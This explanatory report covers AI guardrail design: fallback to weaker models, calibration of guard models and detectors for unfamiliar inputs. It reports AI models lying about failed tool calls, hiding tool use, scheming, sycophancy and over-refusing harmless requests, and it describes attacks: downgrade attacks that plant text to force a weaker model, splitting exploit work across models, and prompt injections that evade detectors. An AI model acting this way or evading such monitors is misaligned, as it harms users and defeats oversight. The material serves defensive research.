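Besides switching to a weaker model, a system can have the main model answer but leave out the details that would do harm. Anthropic's safety assessment of Fable 5.1, the *System Card* (2026), describes a user who asked for a scene in a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model engaged with the scene but withheld the caller's script, because the script would also have worked in real life. It did less well when another user kept asking for a list of political supporters with invented identities. It never wrote the list, but it described how to construct one while refusing.

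A partial answer works only if the main model can identify which part is dangerous, so it is a poor choice when the input is as unfamiliar to the main model as it is to the guardrail. It may suit the Swahili question, because the main model was probably trained on far more Swahili than the guardrail was.

The system can take away some of an agent's permissions, such as sending payments or deleting files, and let the rest of the work continue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a default setting called auto mode, in which a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions.

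Sometimes the filter is unsure about the user rather than the request. A chatbot that can't tell whether someone is an adult could start with the settings it uses for teenagers and lift them once the person proves their age. An adult mistaken for a teenager would face some inconvenience, and lose some privacy if the proof is an identity document. The farmer can't get a restriction lifted this way, because no document would prove what they want the answer for.

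OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to attack it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its automated monitors might affect legitimate security work while the company adjusted them. It also began a pilot that gives users more cyber capability once they have established their identity and trustworthiness.

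### How Fable 5 falls back

The best-documented reduced service is the one Anthropic built for Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, an Opus model answers instead of Fable, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Anthropic wanted to release the model widely without giving everyone its abilities in hacking and biology.

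At launch, Opus 4.8 was the only fallback model. The table shows the later arrangement for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. It draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Refusals and fallback*, and on the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Area | Examples of what triggers it | Model that answers | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
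| Cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Building frontier AI | Distributed training infrastructure, chip design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Asking it to print its private notes in full | None recommended to developers | Yes |

A cascade like the one for Opus 5 triggers the fallback for cybersecurity, and it also checks everything the model reads. A harmless request can therefore fall back because of text the user never typed.

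In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. It may return to Opus after that, because the message that set off the classifier is still in the conversation and can set it off again. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation instead.

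Developers who call Fable from their own software get a refusal by default and have to opt in to the fallback. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends later requests from that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. A refusal returns the normal success code, as do unscreened answers from Microsoft's filter, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it.

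If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has used up its quota, the customer's software gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. The system then fails closed instead of giving a reduced answer. Anthropic tells developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect, but a sudden surge of Swahili questions could exceed a reserve based on ordinary traffic.

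Anthropic charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in areas where it measures few false positives, so a refused biology request costs money but a refused cybersecurity request is free unless the answer had already begun. The charge is small for short requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand refused requests of a thousand tokens each would cost $10. Probing with long agent sessions costs much more. Harmless users also pay when the classifier wrongly flags their requests.

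### Who gets the weaker answer

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but other tests suggest that how often users see one depends heavily on the kind of work they do. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

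This was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so a request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. The Swahili question, with a harm score of 0.04, would probably get through. The margin also makes some jailbreaks harmless, because an attacker who only slightly misleads the classifier may get only an answer that was harmless anyway. Anthropic justified its broad biology classifier by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

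Users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that this had become a running joke, and that one observer said Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some sessions also stopped mid-task.

On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but at first it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. A biology update in August removed most of the fallbacks on everyday health questions, although Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

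How much a fallback lowers performance depends heavily on the task. On Vals AI's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures, so most of that index was unaffected. On Agents' Last Exam, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The second group may have contained harder tasks, though, so the gap doesn't show how much the switch itself lowered the pass rate.

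Anthropic later published a cleaner comparison, using the same model with and without its cyber safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) gives the scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, as 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, without the safeguards, and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with them. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened. As paddo points out, the tasks were in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. Each score had a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the gap. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5 (52.3%).

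### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic originally gave a reduced answer, without saying so, to users who asked for help developing frontier AI models. According to the first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but safeguards would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or fine-tuning a small part of it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

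Many researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's revised *System Card* for Fable 5 (2026) describes a visible fallback to an Opus model instead.

There was a serious argument for hiding the safeguard from users. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. If the safeguard is visible, an attacker can see after every attempt whether the classifier fired and keep rewording the request until it doesn't. A hidden safeguard doesn't give attackers this feedback, so it can target a narrower set of requests and affect fewer harmless users. When Anthropic announced the reversal, it warned that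 users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding the reduction probably offers less protection against the organizations Anthropic was most worried about. A competing AI developer could give Fable 5 problems with known answers, or compare its code with another model's, and notice the drop in quality. An ordinary user is much less likely to run these checks.

The critics' basic objection, according to Goldman, was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. A user who sees a notice can reword the request, try another model or report a mistake. Without a notice, a wrongly flagged researcher might spend days looking for an error in their own work, or publish a result that depends on a deliberately weakened answer. The policy also damaged trust among unaffected users, because they couldn't know whether their own answers had been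 weakened.

Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would be using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. A visible fallback doesn't address either objection.

The argument for weakening an answer without telling the user is especially weak for unfamiliar inputs, because it depends on the safeguard having few false positives, and nobody knows the rate for inputs unlike those the developers tested. Secretly weakening an answer could also hurt a harmless user. If the advice about the pesticide tin were vague or incomplete, the farmer might still follow it, whereas a notice that the answer was limited would give them a reason to call a poison helpline too.

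The notice also has to appear where people will see it. In the early tests of Fable 5, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### When the weaker model is easier to attack

Reduced service assumes that the weaker model can handle the doubtful input safely. The Fable 5.1 system card reports tests of this using prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, supplied the attacks in the first three tests below. The figures are for models running without Anthropic's additional defences, and some of the rates are calculated from the published totals.

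| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of known attacks | 23% | 0.06% (1 of 1,653) | 0.07% (4 of 5,471) |
| Coding, automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% | Almost 90% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | About 12% (21 attacks) | About 0.9% (8 attacks) |

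The fallback made no difference on the known attacks. In the other tests it accounted for most or all of the successful attacks, and paddo concludes from this that the riskiest-looking requests go to the least robust model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8, which handled most of the fallbacks. It received the requests the classifiers found suspicious, so it may have faced harder attacks. Gray Swan had trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, so both sets of attacks may have worked better against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1. The coding attackers also got 200 attempts per scenario, far more than most real attackers could make unnoticed. But if the system had blocked the flagged requests, none of the attacks on the fallback models could have succeeded.

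An attacker might cause the switch on purpose. Because the classifiers check web pages and files, someone could plant text about malware in one to move an agent onto Opus 4.8, and then add instructions that Opus 4.8 is more likely to follow. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack.

Adding probes that inspect material from outside tools before the model acts on it cut the stronger coding attacker's overall success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browsing test, auto mode, which combines such probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions, stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. This is decent evidence for limiting what an agent may do, although the test doesn't separate the effect of blocking actions from that of the probes. An operator that switches an agent to a weaker model should probably also cut the agent's permissions.

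A weaker model may also be more likely to help a user do harm. In Anthropic's automated audit of simulated conversations, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, partly because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic says these models were also less able to provide dangerous help. Still, when a guardrail correctly flags a harmful request, the fallback model may answer it even though the main model would have refused. A system could avoid this by running the main model first and keeping any refusal it gives, but it would then have to run both models.

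### What the weaker model can still give away

Switching to a weaker model withholds only the help that the weaker model can't give. If the weaker model can explain how to make a poisonous gas, switching to it won't keep those instructions from a poisoner.

The Amazon report illustrates this. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and took this as evidence that the jailbreak hadn't exposed any unique ability. By the same reasoning, falling back to Opus 4.8 wouldn't have kept those vulnerabilities from an attacker. The fallback holds Fable to the level of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers fired so consistently in its tests of hacking ability that the company expected Fable 5.1 to perform almost identically to Opus 4.8.

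The right fallback model therefore depends on the type of danger. Opus 5 answers biology questions for Fable because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 itself hands some requests to Opus 4.8.

For the farmer's question, giving less detail is probably better than switching to a weaker model. Reactions between a pesticide and household products are ordinary chemistry, so a weaker model may still be able to help the poisoner. It may also be worse at Swahili, which would make its safety advice less reliable for the farmer.

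An attacker can also split a task between models. The stronger model could solve difficult steps that look harmless, while a weaker one does the steps that a classifier would flag. In a test that paddo describes, an outside team failed in 74 hours to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but got four when it also used a weaker model.

The fallback can also split an answer between two models. If a classifier fires while an answer is appearing on the screen, the user keeps the text Fable has already written, and the fallback model continues from it. If a developer has asked for the answer all at once, Anthropic's system discards Fable's partial text and the fallback model starts again. Discarding the text is safer when even part of an answer could be dangerous, but a harmless user may lose something useful.

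Keeping a conversation on the weaker model makes it harder for an attacker to split a task within it, but they can start another conversation or use a different account. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. If the attacker runs the weaker model on their own computer, Anthropic's records will contain only the innocent-looking half of the task.

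## Whether the guardrail's warning can be trusted

A fallback for unfamiliar requests depends on some sign that the guardrail's verdict is unreliable. The guardrail's own confidence is the easiest sign to check.

### Confidence and calibration

Many guardrails are language models that give their verdict as a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word. If *a* is the logit for "unsafe" and *b* is the logit for "safe", the harm score is

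*p* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

The guardrail's confidence in its verdict is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, so it is 96% for the Swahili question.

Researchers usually check such numbers with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% in one bin and 90–100% in the next. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

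calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

*n* is the number of verdicts in a bin, *N* is the total number of verdicts, and the sum is over all bins. Suppose 800 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

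In October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues published the first systematic evidence that attacks worsen guardrails' calibration, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on requests, at 14.4%, and several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On requests disguised by jailbreaks, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

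The last two figures are an odd combination. An F1 score of 92.8% means that WildGuard got at most about 13% of the cases wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. Unless one of the figures is mistaken, at least 21 of the 35 points of calibration error must therefore come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so a high value doesn't show that a guardrail is confident when it is wrong.

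*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) measured how confident three small prompt-injection detectors were when they missed an attack. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and kept it while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was harmless stayed between 99% and 100%.

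This result was partly inevitable because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. Every missed attack therefore scored below 0.028, which means over 97% confidence that it was safe. Biswas acknowledges this, but found that missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, so most weren't close to the threshold.

An ordinary audit could miss this problem. The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 6.2% on a mixture of 60 injections and 778 harmless documents, but 90.7% on the injections alone. Injections made up only 7% of the mixture, so even scoring them all zero would have added just 7 points to the overall error. It would add less in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. The detector still caught 78% of these injections because its threshold was very low. Its scores were useless as probabilities, but they ranked most injections above most harmless documents.

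All three detectors missed between 69% and 97% of hidden instructions with harmless wording, such as an order to replace words with emoji. Ordinary surrounding text made one detector, ProtectAI-v2, more confident in the wrong verdict. It gave such instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. In a further test, 600 characters of coherent text around an instruction lowered its score to 0.007, while the same length of meaningless padding left it at 0.60.

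### Repairing the numbers

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the two logits by a number *T*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*) / *T*))

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. If *T* is 4, a harm score of 0.04 becomes 0.31, and the guardrail's confidence about the Swahili question falls from 96% to 69%. Hu reported in September 2026 that all six general-purpose models in the Safety-Flag tests were overconfident. The best values of *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

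This makes the scores better calibrated but doesn't help a system pick out the unreliable verdicts. Every other request with a score of 0.04 also moves to 0.31, so the order stays the same. A system that abstains on the least confident fifth of its cases will still abstain on the same cases.

The repair also needs suitable examples. Hu chose *T* using half of the test items and measured the improvement on the other half. Liu and colleagues chose it on one benchmark and applied it to the rest, which is closer to an operator's situation when input is unfamiliar. In their test, WildGuard's average error on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. The two studies used different models, but the difference in their results suggests that a temperature chosen on English chat wouldn't help much with chemistry questions in Swahili.

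A low calibration error doesn't make a guardrail good, either. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error but missed more than half of the harmful items. Dedicated guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed 50% of harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of those items were outside its scope.

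Developers can also train a guard to produce calibrated scores from the start. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models finish each partial answer 16 times, and trained a guard to predict the share of harmful endings. The guard's average calibration error was 71.9% lower than the best competitor's. But the test prompts came from the same three collections as the training prompts, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the guard would be on unfamiliar input.

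### What abstaining buys

A guard's low confidence can be a useful warning of error on the kind of material it was built for. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested ResponseGuard, which reads a request, the answer and any image and gives its verdict immediately. Its error rate was 17.2% across all cases and 5.5% on the half where it was most confident.

That improvement requires sending 500 of every 1,000 cases to a person or a stronger model. Those 500 include about 144 of the guard's 172 mistakes, but also 356 cases it had judged correctly. The guard was at least less confident on images, where it made more mistakes. Its average confidence was 83.5% on images and 89.5% on text.

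In the same study, a guard that reasoned in writing before its verdict gave almost no usable warning, because 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. An operator can't pick out the least confident verdicts if nearly all have the same confidence. This matters when choosing the stronger judge in a cascade, because that judge may also need to pass some cases to a person.

An operator can instead train a separate model to predict whether the guardrail's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests this approach with three guardrails and 13 public datasets. It trains the predictor on 12 datasets and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset so that the test material always comes from a new source.

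They then ranked each guardrail's verdicts by their predicted chance of being right and accepted only the highest-ranked. Across all cases, the guardrails were wrong 33% to 44% of the time. With the best predictors, the guardrails could decide 37.5% to 52.0% of cases at a selective risk (the error rate on those cases) of 15%, or 23.8% to 36.1% at a risk of 10%.

An operator couldn't count on those rates with a new kind of input. Faulkner and colleagues measured the risk at each cut-off using the test data's correct labels, and an operator wouldn't have such labels for new inputs. The predicted probabilities couldn't replace the labels, since even the best predictor had a calibration error of 20.6%. The ranking was more reliable, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their tests across languages.

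A model that can predict when a yes-or-no verdict is wrong can also give the right verdict, so relying on this kind of warning is close to asking a second judge. The most accurate predictors in the study were versions of GPT-5.4 given ten worked examples, and GPT-5.4 is much more capable than the guardrails it was checking. The operator therefore also has to worry about mistakes that the predictor and the guardrail share.

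### Measuring unfamiliarity

When a guardrail is wrong but confident, its confidence score doesn't reveal the error. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect unfamiliar inputs without relying on a single classifier's score.

An ensemble is a group of guards that do the same job. On familiar requests they should give similar scores, because their training taught them all the same thing, while on unfamiliar ones they may differ. Developers can measure this disagreement by the variance of the scores:

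variance = (1 / *k*) × Σ (*s* − average score)²

where *k* is the number of guards and *s* is each guard's score. Feng and colleagues used a simpler rule and took the highest of five scores. If five guards gave the Swahili question 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.70, the average would be 0.17 and the question would pass, but the highest score would flag it. This works only if the guards actually disagree, and those five rarely did.

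Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1 / *n*) × Σ log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. To build a detector, developers train a language model on ordinary safe conversations and treat high perplexity as a sign of strangeness. But the formula averages over the whole text, so it can hide a few very strange tokens. If one token in that text of 100 had a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead, the perplexity would rise only to about 10.5.

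The Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations, the internal numbers that Anthropic's probe also reads. Developers record the activations for many safe conversations and calculate their average, **μ**, and their covariance matrix, **Σ**, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. For a new input with activations **f**, the distance is

*D* = √((**f** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**f** − **μ**))

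With only one activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Two unrelated activations might have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that is 5 away from the average on both is then half a standard deviation away on the first and five on the second, so its distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5. The input is unusual almost entirely because of the second activation. Developers then choose a cut-off, such as the distance that only 1% of familiar inputs exceed.

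### What the detectors caught

These detectors are hard to test on commercial guardrails, which are trained on so many kinds of harm that researchers can't easily find a new one. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), appeared in May 2026 and includes seven unfamiliar kinds of failure. In four of them, the whole conversation is unusual. In the other three (scheming, extreme sycophancy and attempts to control the user), the requests are of a familiar kind and only the AI's answers are new.

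They combined the guard with a detector by adding their scores:

combined score = guard score + *λ* × detector score

They chose the largest *λ* that didn't reduce the share of familiar harms caught, and set the threshold so that the system flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They didn't tune either number on unfamiliar examples. The table shows the share of harmful conversations that a 9-billion-parameter guard caught.

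| Kind of harm | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
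| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar harms | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of harms caught, rose from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar harms. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best combination still missed about three in five of those harms.

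The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, and hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools. Perplexity failed to detect the deception about tools because only a few tokens in those conversations were unusual. Sycophantic answers were easier to detect because they were full of extravagant praise.

The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. The activations of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can discard distinctions that don't matter for its training data, in which case the activations of a new kind of failure may fall among those of familiar conversations. The distance added relatively little for sycophantic answers, which lay near the line. It added more in relative terms for insecure code, which lay far from the line, but from a base of zero.

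More varied training data isn't a reliable substitute for a detector. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven left-out kinds of harm and tested them on the seventh. They compared these guards with a group of guards each trained on one extra kind, counting a harm as caught if any guard in the group flagged it. Training on all six together clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

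They also asked instruction-following models to state their certainty and added that to the guard's score. Across six base models, the change in average recall ranged from a 1.0-point loss to a 2.9-point gain.

### The price in Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

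The detector's warnings were false alarms about harm, but it correctly marked Swahili as unfamiliar, because the guard had learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations in English. The guard's perfect score may mean that it can judge Swahili conversations, or only that it passes anything in Swahili. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because it has no harmful Swahili conversations.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples that define what is normal for the detector. The share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The fix takes little work, since a Swahili speaker spending two minutes on each conversation could check all 20 in 40 minutes.

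But the repair changes only the detector. It doesn't make the guard better at judging Swahili, so the guard gives the same verdicts as before, now mostly without a warning. The farmer's question would probably pass, and so would the same question from the poisoner. Twenty everyday Swahili conversations might also make the detector treat a pesticide question as normal because of its language, although none of them is about chemistry. An operator should therefore test the guard on harmful and harmless Swahili requests before turning the warning off.

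### Learning from new attacks

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, used the same kind of distance to find new jailbreaks and learn from them. Their guard is a small language model with 137 million parameters. It measures how far a request is from the average safe request and from the average unsafe one, and uses the smaller of the two distances:

*D* = min(*D*(safe), *D*(unsafe))

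A request therefore counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. The cut-off was the distance that 1% of the training requests exceeded. To test the detector, Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 harmful requests with ten jailbreak techniques and mixed in 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct.

The guard then updated a small part of its parameters on each flagged jailbreak. For a typical technique, it reached its best detection rate after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. The slowest technique took 38. The guard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, so the updates did little to reduce its existing performance.

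A detection rate of about 96% is consistent with MOOD's low recall because the two tests measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted a request as detected if it looked strange, and many of their disguises were very strange, including ciphers, translation into Zulu, and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. MOOD's detector was just as good at catching visible strangeness, since it flagged nearly all the Swahili. It failed on conversations that looked ordinary, such as a routine tool call followed by a false report that the call had worked.

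AdaptiveGuard also had an advantage in training, because Yang and colleagues gave it 17,176 jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input, which MOOD's rules forbid. Its detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, against 1% in MOOD. On MOOD's own jailbreaks, the best combination caught 70%, which is much closer to AdaptiveGuard's result than the overall average is. The studies don't conflict much, and MOOD is the better guide to failures that nobody has anticipated.

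The test of AdaptiveGuard left out harmless requests that look unfamiliar, which would be common in real use. Suppose a service receives 9,700 ordinary requests, 290 harmless ones in an unfamiliar language, and 10 disguised attacks. A detector that flags 3.5% of the ordinary requests and 95% of the other 300 will flag about 625 requests, of which only 9 or 10 are attacks.

Letting a guard learn automatically from the prompts it flags would be risky. Every prompt that AdaptiveGuard learned from in the experiments was an attack, because Yang and colleagues made them all from harmful requests. A deployed guard that treated each flagged prompt as harmful would learn mostly from harmless people. It could also learn to block everything in Zulu and still get a perfect score on this test, which contained no harmless prompts in Zulu. Someone should check flagged prompts before the guard learns from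 them.

### What a warning is worth, and what silence is worth

A warning that an input is unfamiliar means that the guardrail's measured error rates may not apply to it, not that the verdict is wrong. Biswas trained a classifier that could distinguish ordinary attacks from three unfamiliar kinds almost perfectly. The prompt injection detectors caught between 86% and 99% of jailbreaks, one of the unfamiliar kinds, but missed most of the harmlessly worded instructions hidden in documents. How different an attack looked therefore didn't predict whether the detectors would miss it.

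A warning also does not mean that the request is harmful. If 1 in 1,000 Swahili requests is harmful and the detector flags nearly all Swahili requests, then about 1 in 1,000 flagged requests is harmful.

If a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, its warning should override the guardrail's high confidence, as it would need to for the Swahili question. On familiar inputs, the guardrail's low confidence is the more useful warning. Neither signal reliably finds requests that people themselves disagree about, so those need separate measures like the ones Yadav tested.

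The absence of a warning is worth much less than operators might assume. If the guard and its detectors raise no flag,

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a particular kind of harm, and the system performs as well as MOOD's best combination, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the system raises no alarm, the chance that a conversation contains the harm falls to about 1 in 11,000 for familiar harms, but only to about 1 in 1,600 for an unfamiliar harm with average recall. For insecure code, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

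An operator can do this calculation only for kinds of harm that someone has already tested the guardrail on. For any other kind, the recall is unknown and could be close to zero, as it was for insecure code. The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence of safety when an attacker can keep rewording a request until it sets off no warning.

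## What false refusals and missed harms cost

When a request is flagged as unfamiliar, the best of the five responses depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad a false refusal or a missed harm would be.

### When blocking is cheaper

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *c* the cost of a false refusal and *L* the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is a mistake only when the request is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Letting the request through is a mistake only when it is harmful, so its average cost is *pL*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

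*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold for blocking a request is a 1/101 chance of harm, or about 1%, so the system should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Banks sometimes reason the same way. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

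The guardrail applied a threshold of 0.5 to the Swahili question. For calibrated scores, that threshold makes sense only if a missed harm and a false refusal are equally bad. If the question's score of 0.04 were a true probability of harm, blocking would be the better choice whenever a missed harm was more than 24 times as bad as a false refusal.

Each cost is the difference in outcome between answering and refusing. For a harmless user, *c* includes the loss of a useful answer as well as the annoyance. *L* is the extra harm from answering, so it is small if the poisoner could easily find the same instructions elsewhere. Elkan warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, a well-known dataset on bank loans counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost, but doesn't count that profit as a gain when the bank lends to one.

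### When a second opinion is worth its price

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a classifier that can abstain. If every wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *d*, the classifier should abstain whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − *d* or less. With *d* at 0.2, a guardrail would pass requests that are less than 20% likely to be harmful, block those that are more than 80% likely, and abstain on the rest.

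Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed price, but another judge also makes mistakes. Suppose the judge costs *k* per case, misses a share *m* of harmful requests and wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless ones. Asking it then costs *k* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fc* on average. This is cheaper than letting the request through if

*k* < *p*(1 − *m*)*L* − (1 − *p*)*fc*

and cheaper than blocking if

*k* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c* − *pmL*

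The opinion is worth getting only if both conditions hold. It can never be worth more than *c* per case, because the system could instead block the request and lose at most *c*.

### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers. A system receives 10,000 unfamiliar requests, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. Each false refusal counts as 1 unit of loss. A human reviewer adds 3 units per case and wrongly decides 5% of both harmful and harmless requests. A stronger judge adds 0.1 units per case, misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. A reduced answer adds 0.3 units for each harmless user and still lets through a fifth of the harm.

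If a missed harm costs 100 and a false refusal costs 1, blocking everything costs 9,800, because it refuses all 9,800 harmless requests. The stronger judge costs 5,490, made up of 1,000 to run it, 490 for the harmless requests it wrongly refuses, and 4,000 for the 40 harmful ones it misses. The table also shows the totals for a much smaller and a much larger *L*.

| Response | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 10,000 |
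|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Let through | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Human review | 30,590 | 31,490 | 130,490 |
| Stronger judge | 1,890 | 5,490 | 401,490 |
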